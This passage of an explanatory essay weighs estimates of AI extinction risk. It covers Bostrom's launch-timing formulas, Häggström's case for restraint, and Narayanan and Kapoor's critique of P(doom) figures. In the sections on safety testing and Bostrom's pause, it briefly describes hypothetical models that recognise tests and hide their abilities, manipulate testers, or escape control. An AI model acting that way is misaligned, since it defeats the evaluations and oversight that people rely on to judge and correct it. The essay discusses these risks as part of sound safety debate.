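A serious flaw is also plausible. In 1954, Los Alamos scientists expected the Castle Bravo bomb test to yield four to eight megatons. It yielded fifteen because they had overlooked the contribution of one form of lithium. The fallout reached a Japanese fishing boat and killed one of its crew.

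Allowing for the chance that an argument is flawed matters most to people who call the risk from AI negligible. Suppose someone argues that a new system has a one-in-ten-million chance of ending humanity. If there is a 5% chance that the argument is flawed, and a 10% risk of catastrophe in that case, the overall risk is about 0.5%. This correction makes almost no difference for someone who already puts the risk at 10%, and it would probably lower the estimate of someone at 95%.

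Ord and colleagues deny that such reasoning would forbid everything. Dropping a pencil might conceivably end the world, but without a plausible mechanism, *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so. They also explain that finding several independent arguments for safety lowers the risk, since the arguments are unlikely to all be wrong.

### Who has to produce the evidence

Because no calculation can settle the matter, a lot depends on who has the burden of proof. Häggström thinks developers should have to show convincingly that a system's risk is small before they release it. Price defends an unequal burden of proof by comparing how bad the two possible mistakes would be. Emergency rooms accept many false alarms about heart attacks because missing a real one is so much worse. By the same reasoning, people who want to dismiss a risk of extinction need much stronger evidence than people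 who want to take it seriously.

Price also describes what can happen when the people eager to launch judge the risk. NASA managers said they aimed for a catastrophic failure rate of one in 100,000 for the Space Shuttle, while the engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman surveyed estimated about one in 100. In January 1986, engineers at the company that supplied the booster seals argued for hours against launching *Challenger* in the cold. NASA officials objected to their advice, the company's managers overruled them, and the seven people on board died.

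Häggström argues that present safety tests cannot show that a model is safe. Testers can try only a fraction of the situations a model will meet in use. A model that recognises a test might hide its abilities, so testers can trust the results only if they already have reason to trust the model. Testers also have to use a model in order to test it, which gives a manipulative model its first chance to influence people.

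These are good objections, but they also create a problem for his own rule. If no available test could satisfy it, the rule amounts to a ban on more capable AI until somebody invents better methods. Häggström accepts something close to such a ban, calling it morally impermissible to build ever more powerful AI without meaningful guarantees. An optimist who only wants developers to be more careful still needs to tell them what evidence would be enough.

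Companies may reply that a rival will build the same thing if they hold back. Häggström thinks this helps to explain their behaviour but does not excuse it. The reply has some force against asking one company to stop alone, since the others would carry on and most of the risk would remain. It is a much weaker objection to rules that bind every company. Häggström wants strict regulation in the United States, followed by binding international agreements.

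### Consent

In medicine, a patient can refuse a treatment however strongly the doctor recommends it. Häggström accepts that giving everyone a similar veto over the risks of AI would not work, because a single objector among eight billion could stop AI, and the same rule would let one person block a dam or a railway. Yet he cites the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's view that anything weaker than a veto does not deserve the name "informed consent", because individuals could no longer opt out.

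Häggström asks instead for collective consent. That would require election campaigns centred on AI risk and voters who understood it well. When he wrote in August 2025, he saw no such campaigns or voters. He points out that even a successful superintelligence would upend work and most of the rest of society, so the companies would need a democratic mandate even if nobody feared extinction.

Aaronson had already questioned this kind of demand in 2023. He wrote that nobody gave earlier inventors the right to unleash the printing press, electricity or the car, and asked by what right anyone would take AI away now that people have seen what it can do. This is a fair reply to the idea that every upheaval needs a vote. It is less convincing when the risk is extinction, because early printers did not warn people that the press had a 10% chance of killing everyone.

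Elections would solve only part of the problem. Only about 4% of the world's people live in the United States, where most of the leading AI companies are, and American voters cannot consent on behalf of everyone else. A majority can also approve a foolish gamble. A vote to wait would bind people who object, including patients whose best hope is a medicine that AI might find in time.

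## The view that the benefits justify the risk

About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent all of these deaths, each year of delay would mean 62 million more deaths. A 0.75% chance of killing everyone alive has the same expected toll, so delaying a year for safety research would save lives on balance only if it lowered that risk by more than 0.75 percentage points.

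Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, works out how much risk people should accept to avoid those ordinary deaths. His support for speed is surprising because his own theses about orthogonality and instrumental convergence underlie much of the case for near-certain catastrophe. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, says the paper shocked people who knew Bostrom as a leading advocate of reducing existential risk. Beff Jezos, a pseudonymous proponent of building AI as fast as possible, praised it, according to Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* (2026).

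Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery, rather than to Russian roulette as other writers had. A patient with severe heart disease has a small but growing chance of dying each day and will probably live only a few more months. A bypass operation carries a much higher chance of death that day, but if it succeeds, the patient gains many years in better health. Waiting a little might still make sense if a more skilful surgeon is on the way. The comparison is useful because it shows that refusing the operation is also risky, but it exaggerates the urgency, since the average person alive today has decades left.

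### Now or never

Bostrom begins with a choice between launching superintelligence immediately and never launching it. Without it, he takes people to have 40 more years of life on average. With it, he assumes that medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, about 0.07% a year. At a constant death rate, the average remaining life is one divided by the rate, which gives about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

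(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, or *x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%.

More generally, let m₀ and m₁ be the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch, and let q₀ and q₁ be the quality of a year of life before and after. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

*x* < 1 − (q₀ × m₁)/(q₁ × m₀).

The cutoff is so high because Bostrom assumes that superintelligence would nearly abolish ageing. If it added only 20 years, so that people had 60 left instead of 40, the cutoff would be 1 − 40/60, or 33%. If life also became twice as good, the cutoff would be 67%.

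### How long to wait

People can also launch later, once safety research has made the launch less dangerous. Suppose the risk *p* falls at a rate *r* a year, in proportion to its current size. Someone who waits another year lives through that year, which is worth one year. The risk falls by about *r* × *p*, and since a successful launch is worth 1/m₁ years, that is worth *r* × *p*/m₁ years. On the other side, she has a chance m₀ of dying before the launch and losing the (1 − *p*)/m₁ years she could have expected from it. Waiting stops being worthwhile when the gains and the loss are equal:

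1 + *r* × *p*/m₁ = m₀ × (1 − *p*)/m₁, which gives *p* = (m₀ − m₁)/(*r* + m₀).

With m₀ = 1/40, m₁ = 1/1,400 and *r* = 0.1, the launch should go ahead once the risk falls to about 19%. If the risk is 50% today, another year of waiting gains about 71 years of expected life per person and loses 17.5, so waiting is better. If the risk is 10%, another year gains 15 years and loses 31.5, so people should launch at once. A risk of 50% takes ln(0.5/0.194)/0.1, or about 9.5 years, to fall to 19%.

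Bostrom's own answer for this case is 9.4 years. The small difference arises because he treats a 10% yearly fall as leaving exactly 90% of the risk after a year, which makes *r* about 0.105 and the cutoff 18.6%. (His table of waiting times seems to contain one slip. For a 95% risk that falls by 1% a year it has 14.3 years, the same as for an 80% risk, but his formula gives about 31.)

The recommended wait is longest when safety improves at a moderate rate. If a 50% risk falls by only 1% a year, people should launch at once, because the deaths during a delay would outweigh the gain in safety. If it falls by 90% a year, they need to wait only 1.7 years.

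The rule depends heavily on m₀, and Bostrom's simplification sets it too high, which exaggerates the harm of waiting. A constant death rate that gives people 40 more years on average is 2.5% a year, which would mean more than 200 million deaths annually. The actual 62 million deaths are about 0.75% of the world's population, because most people are still far from old age. With 0.75% in the formula, the cutoff falls from 19% to about 6%. A 10% risk would then justify waiting nearly five years instead of launching at once, and a 50% risk would justify waiting about 21 years. The second figure is somewhat too high, since people alive today will die at a higher rate as they get older. The correction does not change the 97% cutoff, but it matters a good deal for people who estimate the risk at between 5% and 25%.

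### What changes the answer

Bostrom then adds complications. The table gives the best waiting times from *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* when the risk falls by 10% a year. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

| Assumption | 5% risk today | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | Launch at once | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| Each later year counts 3% less | Launch at once | 2.6 years | 11.3 years | 15.8 years |
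| Life after launch is twice as good | Launch at once | Launch at once | 6.7 years | 11.1 years |
| People are averse to risk (γ = 0.26) | Launch at once | 1.1 years | 8.4 years | 12.5 years |

Discounting future benefits makes people more willing to wait for AGI, because most of the benefits lie centuries away. It has a much larger effect on the choice between building AGI now and never building it, where a 3% discount rate lowers the highest acceptable risk of catastrophe from 97% to about 44%.

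A better life after launch makes people less willing to wait, but only up to a point. If the risk of catastrophe is falling fast enough, waiting raises the chance of reaching that life, however good it is. With a 3% discount rate and a risk that falls by 10% a year, even an infinitely good future would not justify launching immediately if the risk is above 34%.

Taking risk aversion into account favors some added caution. Bostrom observes that few people would flip a coin to either double their remaining life or die on the spot. If γ, which measures risk aversion, is 0.26, a typical value from health economics, a person would want about a 60% chance of winning before accepting that bet. The results of the economist Charles Jones's models also depend heavily on the degree of risk aversion.

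The remaining risk can be very high even after the recommended wait. In the last row of the table, someone who starts with a 50% risk and waits 8.4 years still launches with a 21% chance of killing everyone. If safety research halved the risk every year, it would be about 4% at launch, but nobody knows how quickly the risk will fall.

Nobody knows the starting risk either, so Bostrom models a developer who considers seven levels, from 1% to 99%, equally likely. Each time safety work cuts the risk by a fifth, the developer runs a test, which the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. In one scenario, the tests lengthen the average pause before launch from 1.5 to 3 years and lower the average risk at launch from 15% to 11.5%. In another, they shorten the pause from 6.3 to 4.2 years and leave the risk slightly higher. Testing helps in both scenarios, because the developer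 can launch early after good results and wait after bad ones. But the tests are crude, since a system with a 20% chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. The model also leaves out Häggström's worry that a system might recognise a test and behave well until it was over.

People of different ages should want different launch dates even if they agree on all the facts. Under the simple rule with *r* = 0.1, someone with five years left should favour launching at any risk below 66%, while someone with 60 years left should wait until it falls to 14%. If the risk is 50% today, the older person would launch now and the younger one in 13 years. Bostrom adds that the sick and the poor have less to lose, so a policy that gives extra weight to the worst-off should generally launch sooner.

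He rejects one argument for waiting, that a life is more or less full at 70. He argues that old age is often unpleasant because of illness and loneliness, and that superintelligence might cure the illness. Even now, old people value their time. In a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health.

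### Fast to AGI, then a short pause

Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers build AGI and before they release it widely. Researchers could then examine the system itself instead of guessing what it will be like, and use it to speed up their work. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first three and a half months, 25% a year for the next year, 5% or 10% a year for five years, and 2% a year after that.

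On these figures, a pause of 1.3 years after AGI arrives would cut a 20% risk to about 10.5%. Spending the same time on safety before AGI exists, with the risk falling by 5% a year, would cut it only to 18.7%. If only a limited delay is possible, it should therefore come after AGI arrives. Bostrom's motto is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In one case, AGI would normally arrive in five years and the starting risk is 20%. If developers could build it immediately, his best plan is to do so, pause for 1.3 years, and launch it 3.7 years ahead of schedule.

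This advice is only as good as the rates it assumes. Bostrom also assumes that all of AI's danger comes at launch, so an AGI that researchers are still studying is harmless by definition. That assumption is hard to reconcile with the fear that a capable system could manipulate its testers or escape.

A pause also requires someone able to pause. Bostrom prefers that a leading developer use up its lead on extra precautions, because the pause then ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he puts current leads at a few months. That might cover the first and most productive stage, which would cut a 20% risk to about 14%, but not the year after it. A race to AGI would not lengthen the lead.

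He is more wary of government-imposed pauses. If a pause came too early, people might lose patience with it before it could do the most good. An exemption for national security could push the work into the military, and a ban that some countries ignored would leave the work to the least cooperative countries. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during a ban, so AI could advance explosively once it ended. A strictly enforced worldwide ban could avoid some of these problems, but he fears that it might never end.

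### Objections and Bostrom's replies

Bostrom takes a person-affecting view, meaning he counts only the interests of people who already exist. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, likened this to planning for someone who wants to stay alive and doesn't care whom he kills. The comparison is unfair, because Bostrom's calculation gives every living person equal weight. Habryka's better argument is that earlier generations who reasoned this way would have risked everything for even the slightest chance of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago.

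Bostrom replied that the person-affecting view may deserve some weight alongside other moral views, though he does not hold it as the whole truth. He thinks somebody should work out what it implies, as he had done for the impersonal view in earlier papers. He added that governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to serving everyone who might ever live. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations but denied that they are indifferent to extinction.

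Even a little concern for future generations changes the result. In the example where the risk starts at 50% and falls by about a tenth of its value each year, launching after 9.5 years gives people alive today about 899 more years on average. Waiting 20 years would reduce that by a tenth, to 807 years, but would cut the risk of human extinction from 19% to under 7%.

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, objected that the calculation also ignores much of what *existing* people want, such as for their children to be happy, for the world not to end, and perhaps to live in a world they can understand. A surgeon would ask the patient about such things. Bostrom answered that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so the two roughly cancel out. He added that AI might help people understand the world, and that his analysis could inform the choice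 whoever makes it. He left the wish for the world not to end for a separate study of existential risk. But people alive now have that wish, so leaving it out biases the answer towards speed even on a person-affecting view. Häggström suspects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse they would accept for a chance to live to 1,000, would refuse even 1%. He also faults Bostrom for saying nothing about consent.

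Several readers complained that Bostrom barely examines other routes to a longer life. He does show that if ordinary deaths became as rare before the launch as he expects them to be after a successful one, the best pause would grow to nearly 15 years, assuming AGI is already available, the starting risk is 50% and the discount rate is low. But he never estimates how likely such a breakthrough is. Even a partial breakthrough would matter, since under the simple rule, doubling people's remaining life expectancy to 80 years lowers the acceptable risk from 19% to about 10%. Bostrom agreed in the discussion that progress against ageing would be a good reason to delay superintelligence. He said this progress had been slow so far but AI short of superintelligence might speed it up, which is one more reason to put any pause late.

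Another commenter pointed out that death is not the worst thing that could happen. An AI that obeyed a few powerful people might leave everyone else in permanent servitude, but Bostrom's formula counts a catastrophe only as the end of life. If half of all catastrophes left people alive for 1,400 years in conditions as bad as the good outcome is good, the 97% cutoff would fall to 65%. Bostrom notes that the formula could also err in the other direction, because a misaligned superintelligence might not kill everyone.

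He has also said that it would be highly misleading to call a 97% risk acceptable. The now-or-never model shows only that launching raises average life expectancy at any risk up to 97%. The average would be the same if a launch were *certain* to kill 97% of people and let the other 3% live for 1,400 years, and hardly anyone would think that launch worthwhile. The paper ends by denying that its analysis supports any particular policy on its own.

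Häggström thinks Bostrom uses such disclaimers to avoid responsibility for a reckless conclusion. The complaint has some basis. At the end of his paper, Bostrom calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence, without limiting this to the person-affecting view. In the version on his website, he writes that it "becomes clear" that people would live longer on average if superintelligence came reasonably soon. The forum version has "plausible" instead of "clear", which is as much as his models can support.

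### Protection against other dangers

Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives has no reason to hurry to cure ageing, since new generations replace the old, but might still want superintelligence as protection against other threats. Bostrom suggests it could help governments avoid wars and defend people against engineered diseases.

In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021), Binder weighs this protection against the danger of the AI itself. The rule for waiting can be adapted to the same problem. Let *h* be the yearly chance of extinction from other causes, and suppose that a successful superintelligence would remove it. The launch should go ahead when the risk from AI has fallen to

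*p* = *h*/(*r* + *h*).

With *r* = 0.1, a background risk of 0.2% a year gives a cutoff of about 2%, and a background risk of 1% a year gives about 9%. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. The model also worryingly implies that selfish people should accept more risk, because their yearly chance of dying is much higher than humanity's.

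The weak point is *h*, which nobody can measure and which AI may increase. Bostrom thinks that if death rates change sharply around the time AGI arrives, they will more likely rise than fall, because weaker systems could spread biological weapons or help to start a war. He takes this as a reason to keep the final pause short. It would be a strange reason to start building AGI, since the danger would come from the weaker systems built along the way.

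### The developers' version

Amodei has made a less mathematical case in two essays. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) describes AI that would amount to a "country of geniuses" in a data centre and might compress a century of scientific progress into a decade. According to Häggström, *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) covers misalignment, misuse, concentrated power, lost jobs and unknown threats, and proposes ways to reduce these dangers, but Amodei insists throughout that developers must keep advancing. He ends by expressing faith that humanity will find the strength and wisdom it needs, seemingly at the last minute, and adds that there is "no time to lose".

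A century of progress in a decade would be a huge benefit, but it might not extend lives to 1,400 years. If it gave people only 20 more years, then under Bostrom's simple rule they should wait until the risk was below 7%, compared with 19% if ageing nearly disappeared. If the risk starts at 25% and falls at a rate of 0.1 a year, the rule justifies waiting about 13 years in the first case and two and a half years in the second. Anyone who argues for speed because of better medicine therefore has to specify how much medicine would improve.

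The argument depends more on the claim that there is no alternative to pressing on. If others are going to build superintelligence anyway, a careful company can only affect who gets there first and how safely. If the risk is 20% when a careless rival wins and 15% when the careful company does, joining the race looks like a way to save lives, even though 15% would be a terrible risk to take for its own sake. But if the extra competitor makes everyone hurry, and both risks rise by ten percentage points, joining has made things worse whoever wins. Häggström also objects to the heroic tone of the ending, which he thinks could lead someone in Amodei's position to act without asking the rest of humanity.

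Amodei does not accept that continuing to develop AI is likely to end in catastrophe. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he writes that people who do not build AI systems every day badly underestimate "how difficult it is to predict AI behavior from first principles". He has learned from more than a decade of work on such systems that neat theories about them often turn out to be wrong, so he distrusts the argument that almost any goal would lead a superintelligence to seek power. Häggström replies that nobody denied the complications, and that if Amodei has learned something in the laboratory that makes the argument fail in a way that favours humanity, he should explain what it is.

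Amodei's experience is a fair reason to doubt anyone who is nearly certain of doom. It does not show that the danger is small, because a system that is hard to predict could also turn out worse than the theory suggests. If nobody can predict from first principles how advanced AI will behave, it is also hard to be confident that it will deliver a century of progress in ten years.

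## The view that the probabilities are too weak to guide policy

Bostrom's waiting times and Häggström's case for restraint both start from a probability of catastrophe. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think nobody has one that a government should act on. They first argued this in 2024, in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, and reissued the essay in autumn 2026, when P(doom) was getting a lot of news coverage. In a new introduction for their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they object that people take a P(doom) for the output of a tested method, when no such method exists. They add that they aren't accusing forecasters of trying to mislead anyone, and that numbers usually improve a forecast.

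They also accept that people can, in principle, give a probability to an event that has never happened, so Hubinger's 10% is meaningful as a measure of how strongly he believes something. But they dispute whether anyone's belief about this is a good guide to the danger.

### Three ways to justify a number

Narayanan and Kapoor ask how a forecaster could persuade someone who doubts a probability estimate. One way is induction from past cases. A car insurer estimates a driver's risk from how often similar drivers, called the reference class, have crashed. Choosing a different class might change the estimate by 20%, which an insurer can tolerate. For extinction by AI, people have tried using animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. None of these helps much in predicting whether anyone will build superintelligence or lose control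 of it.

Another way to arrive at a probability is to deduce it from a theory. In one story, Sherlock Holmes puts the chance of catching a suspect at exactly two-thirds, because he has worked out that the man is searching for a jewel inside one of six busts of Napoleon. Nobody understands AI well enough to make that kind of deduction. Some researchers estimate how much computing power AGI will need by assuming that it needs about as much as a human brain. Even if that assumption is right, we still wouldn't know whether people could control AGI.

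Narayanan and Kapoor allow one exception, asteroid impacts. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate from them how often much larger ones happen. Data from nuclear tests, plus some physics, give a rough estimate of how large an impact would have to be for its dust to darken the sky long enough to ruin agriculture worldwide. So the probability of a catastrophe without precedent can still be estimated credibly, as long as small and large cases obey the same physics.

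Harford sees some hope of doing the same for AI, because the Tetlock project he describes also forecasts losses of a billion pounds or a thousand lives, which people can observe. The blogger titotal is rightly doubtful in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*. AI has caused too few deaths to establish a trend, and any trend would describe present technology rather than the future systems people fear.

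Forecasters without past cases or a theory have to rely on judgement. In a 2022 tournament, the estimates of a fairly worried AI expert and a fairly relaxed superforecaster differed by a factor of at least 100. Their written reasons didn't help much. One was that AI might cool the Earth because computers run faster in the cold, and wipe out humanity by accident. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to such speculation, but they see no special knowledge behind it.

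Carissa Véliz, an Oxford philosopher who has written a book on prediction, also thinks the estimates are "all over the place because we are clueless". But she thinks the superforecasters' low figures are probably closer to the truth, according to The Irish Times' *If AI has a ‘10% chance’ of killing us all by 2030* (2026). Narayanan and Kapoor would also trust forecasting experts over AI experts if they had to choose. So none of the three really considers all the estimates equally uninformative.

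### Forecasts that nobody can score

Nobody can score a forecast of extinction by waiting to see what happens, as Harford pointed out, so a track record that might make up for a missing explanation would have to come from other questions. Narayanan and Kapoor add that scores on other questions are little help in telling whether someone exaggerates rare risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true probability of every event they forecast. F always reports it, and G does too, except that she never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, G overstates the probability of one event in a hundred, by less than a percentage point. To be 95% sure that F scores better, a judge would need around a hundred million forecasts from each under the logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened.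 Under the Brier score, which uses the squared gap between forecast and outcome, the judge would need about a trillion.

These numbers are so large because F and G answer *different* questions, so luck in the questions swamps the small difference in skill. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. Let ε be G's lowest forecast, here 0.01. Under the logarithmic score, F's average lead per question is about ε²/4 and the variance of that lead is also about ε²/4, so the number of questions needed is roughly

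1.645² × (ε²/4) / (ε²/4)² ≈ 11/ε² ≈ 110,000.

The Brier score gives a similar figure. Only about 1,100 of those questions would concern events with a true chance below 1%, and a judge could ask just those. That would be a lot of work, but it is possible, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor suggest.

Their better argument doesn't need this arithmetic. Someone who has called many elections correctly might announce, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe the announcement, because skill at predicting elections is no sign of skill at predicting alien landings. Likewise, estimating the probabilities of a thousand rare events in politics or medicine well wouldn't show that someone can do the same for superintelligence.

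Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People often become AI researchers because they believe AI can change the world, and in some safety circles a high P(doom) has become a sign of commitment. Both are plausible sources of bias. Their third argument, about scoring rules, is weaker. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 90% chance that the risk is 0.01% and a 10% chance that it is 10%. Scoring rules encourage her to report the average, about 1%, although Narayanan and Kapoor think the median, 0.01%, might be closer to what we mean by her true belief. But the average is the right figure for a decision, because nearly all of the expected harm comes from the one-in-ten chance that the risk is serious, which the median ignores.

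Harford doubts that even an accurate probability would be much use. He describes a mainframe maker that carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Its planners hardly considered whether the computing would happen in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles, which was what the company needed to know. Similarly, nobody could work out from a correct 10% estimate of catastrophe whether to guard against an engineered plague or a coup.

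Focusing on extinction can also hide enormous disasters. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, by two long-standing critics of environmental doom-mongering, mentions a 2025 study from the research organisation RAND that ruled out nuclear war as a cause of extinction. There are too few usable warheads to kill everyone, though a war might kill hundreds of millions or even billions.

### Reasons that citizens can inspect

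Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to companies or academics using these forecasts, but they do object when a government uses one to restrict people, for example by banning the release of open models, which anyone can download and modify. They argue that in a liberal democracy the state should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Officials who impose a burdensome rule owe the public an explanation beyond a forecaster's feeling that the probability is about 10%.

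*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) argues that a measure needs especially strong reasons if it restricts people before there is evidence of harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses the normal process of making law. It cites the US government's past restrictions on exporting encryption software and its criminal investigation of a programmer who released some. Courts and officials eventually undid those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

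The encryption case is a good warning about harmful mistakes, but the principle behind it is incomplete. A government that allows a dangerous project also exposes people to the consequences of a controversial belief, namely that developers can keep the project under control. Reasonable people can reject that belief too. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, while Price put it on those who want to dismiss the danger. They disagree about which side should lose when the evidence is poor, so neither can settle the matter by pointing out that it is poor.

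### Policies that do not need the number

*AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that AI will transform society at roughly the pace of earlier technologies such as electricity, and that people will remain in control. As an alternative to basing policy on probabilities, it recommends that governments choose policies that help, or at least do no harm, even if the assumptions behind them are wrong. Most of these policies build resilience, the capacity to absorb a shock and recover from it.

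To defend against biological weapons, for example, laboratories that make DNA to order could screen orders better, and trusted experts could look for gaps in the defences by trying to make dangerous compounds with AI's help. Hospitals, schools and power companies could use AI to find their own security flaws before attackers do. They consider keeping powerful AI away from most people a much more brittle defence, because a single discovery that made models cheap to train would defeat it.

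Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024) that Narayanan and Kapoor use probabilities without admitting it. She asks how much they think restricting AI development would increase existential risk, since they say it probably would, and which range they mean when they call for policies that suit "a range of possible estimates". They came close to giving a figure when Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist with a P(doom) of 15%. They wrote that this was about a thousand times too high to count as optimism, which implies a threshold of around 0.015%.

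Still, rejecting a policy implies less than a precise number. It implies only that the risk is below the level at which the policy would be worth its cost. Suppose a precaution costs the equivalent of 1,000 lives and would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, whatever that risk is. Counting only the 8.3 billion people now alive, it is worthwhile if the risk is above

1,000 / (0.1 × 8,300,000,000) ≈ 1.2 in a million.

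Almost everyone in the debate puts the risk higher than that, so they can adopt the precaution without agreeing on a number. Suppose a one-year halt would also cut the risk by a tenth, but would lead to 62 million deaths, as it might if superintelligence would prevent all deaths. The halt would then be worthwhile only if the risk is above 7.5%. In *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, one reader of Hanania commented that a 2% and a 17% chance of extinction call for much the same response. That is true of the precaution, but the halt would be worthwhile at 17% and not at 2%. Narayanan and Kapoor are right that governments can do a lot without knowing the number, but governments need some view of it to reject measures like the halt.

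### Does uncertainty make a danger small?

The economist Tyler Cowen (2023) went further in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, concluding from the same ignorance that "we should take the plunge". He argued that nobody can foresee the effects of AI, just as nobody at the beginning of the printing press foresaw what it would bring. He recommended "radical agnosticism", under which every specific scenario, including extinction, is unlikely.

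The blogger Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, says this argument makes the mistake of reasoning that since we have no idea what will happen, it will be fine. He imagines astronomers spotting an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. The aliens might be scientists, traders, missionaries or long dead, and one could list a hundred such possibilities. It would be silly to conclude from the list that the chance of the aliens killing us is 1%, because the possibilities aren't equally likely.

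Past cases don't support Cowen either. One could argue that humanity has survived about a hundred major inventions, which suggests a risk near zero. Alexander answers that a more intelligent human species has replaced its predecessor about a dozen times, which suggests a risk near 100%. The gap between these estimates supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about reference classes, but it doesn't justify treating the risk as negligible.

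Alexander goes too far in the other direction when he writes that total uncertainty about a statement calls for a probability of 50%. AI might kill everyone, leave people alive but powerless, or leave them in charge. Under that rule, someone who knew nothing would have to give each of these 50%, for a total of 150%. His own figure for extinction is 33%, which he reached by thinking about the question a lot. That judgement may be sensible, but a sceptical official could not inspect it. A reader of *Response to Tyler Cowen’s Existential risk*, another reply to Cowen, drew the more modest lesson that radical uncertainty should make the optimists more pessimistic and the pessimists more optimistic.

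Alexander also leaves out part of Cowen's argument when he quotes him. Cowen thinks the long, calm period in which most Americans have lived is ending anyway, so refusing AI would not preserve it. He expects that America would instead face an equally uncertain future without AI's benefits, and perhaps with China in the lead. This argument compares one uncertain future with another, so it is not an example of the safe uncertainty fallacy. But it requires Cowen to predict that AI's good effects will considerably outweigh the bad, and shortly afterward he says that nobody can predict even the medium-term effects of such technologies.

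Narayanan and Kapoor are more careful than Cowen and never infer that AI is safe, but they call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which in early 2025 had about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 until further measurements resolved the uncertainty. They contrast it with nuclear war, where more observation would not help much. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025) objects that someone who knew the whole future would put each risk at either 0% or 100%. The distinction is blurry but has some practical use, because the chance that research could rule out a danger is a reason to investigate it rather than ignore it, as it was with YR4.

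### Expert judgement elsewhere

Governments often act on judgements that nobody can derive from a formula. Hickman's example is the Russian invasion of Ukraine. On December 15, 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave it a 34% chance before 2023. The same day, *Foreign Policy* published an article saying that Moscow probably wouldn't attack. The forecast reached 70% on February 11, two days after Al Jazeera ran the headline "No, Russia Will Not Invade Ukraine". The invasion began on February 24.

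This is a fair example of numbers being more useful than confident prose, but an invasion is easier to forecast than an AI catastrophe. Countries have invaded their neighbours many times, the forecasters could watch the troops gather, and everyone knew the outcome within weeks.

Nuclear war is a closer comparison. According to the AI Futures Project, the middle half of Metaculus forecasts put the chance of a nuclear war before 2050 at between 16% and 40%, and two groups of skilled forecasters differed tenfold in their estimates of the yearly risk of dying in one. Governments work to prevent nuclear war anyway, which suggests that they can act without a reliable probability.

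The same critics compare Narayanan and Kapoor with people who dismissed COVID-19 in early 2020 because a pandemic still depended on unproven assumptions. Those who worried about the virus were right, but they could see case counts doubling, and there is no similar count for AI takeovers. The critics also mention the 1910 panic over Halley's Comet, which proved unfounded. Both examples support taking easy precautions early, but neither shows how strong the evidence must be before a government takes drastic action.

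### Where the two sides agree

In a follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments drastically underinvest in protection against catastrophes and that people worried about existential risk deserve credit for saying so. They accept expected-value calculations for biological threats but not for extinction by AI. They even think Amodei's warning that a swarm of AI agents might take over the whole internet deserves study.

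Good estimates have not been enough to make governments act. A 2019 report for the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned of a respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people, and estimated that most countries could prepare at a cost of $1 to $2 per person a year. Since 2009, at least 11 high-level panels have made recommendations on pandemics, but governments never carried out most of those recommendations. Governments might also fail to act on a more reliable P(doom).

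Kapoor also agrees on some policies with people who expect much faster progress. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), which he wrote with them, supports independent audits, more openness from developers, and keeping AI from running critical systems on its own. It also supports preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement, which is Hubinger's main worry.

The two sides still disagree about open models. Narayanan and Kapoor favour releasing them, cautiously, because wide access helps defenders and stops a few companies from gaining too much power. They admit that releasing models could make a superintelligence harder to control, and advise governments to be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so a government would have to judge before the release how likely superintelligence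 is.

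## Estimating the risk by multiplying the steps that lead to it

Some analysts have tried to give the kind of explanation Narayanan and Kapoor ask for. They list the steps that would have to happen before a catastrophe, estimate the probability of each, and multiply those probabilities. Anyone who disagrees with the result can then look for the step whose estimate they dispute.

For three steps, the rule is

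P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

where P(B | A) is the chance of B if A has already happened. That condition matters. If it rains on 30% of days, but on 60% of days that follow a wet one, the chance of two wet days in a row is 0.3 × 0.6 = 18%, not 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%.

### Carlsmith's six premises

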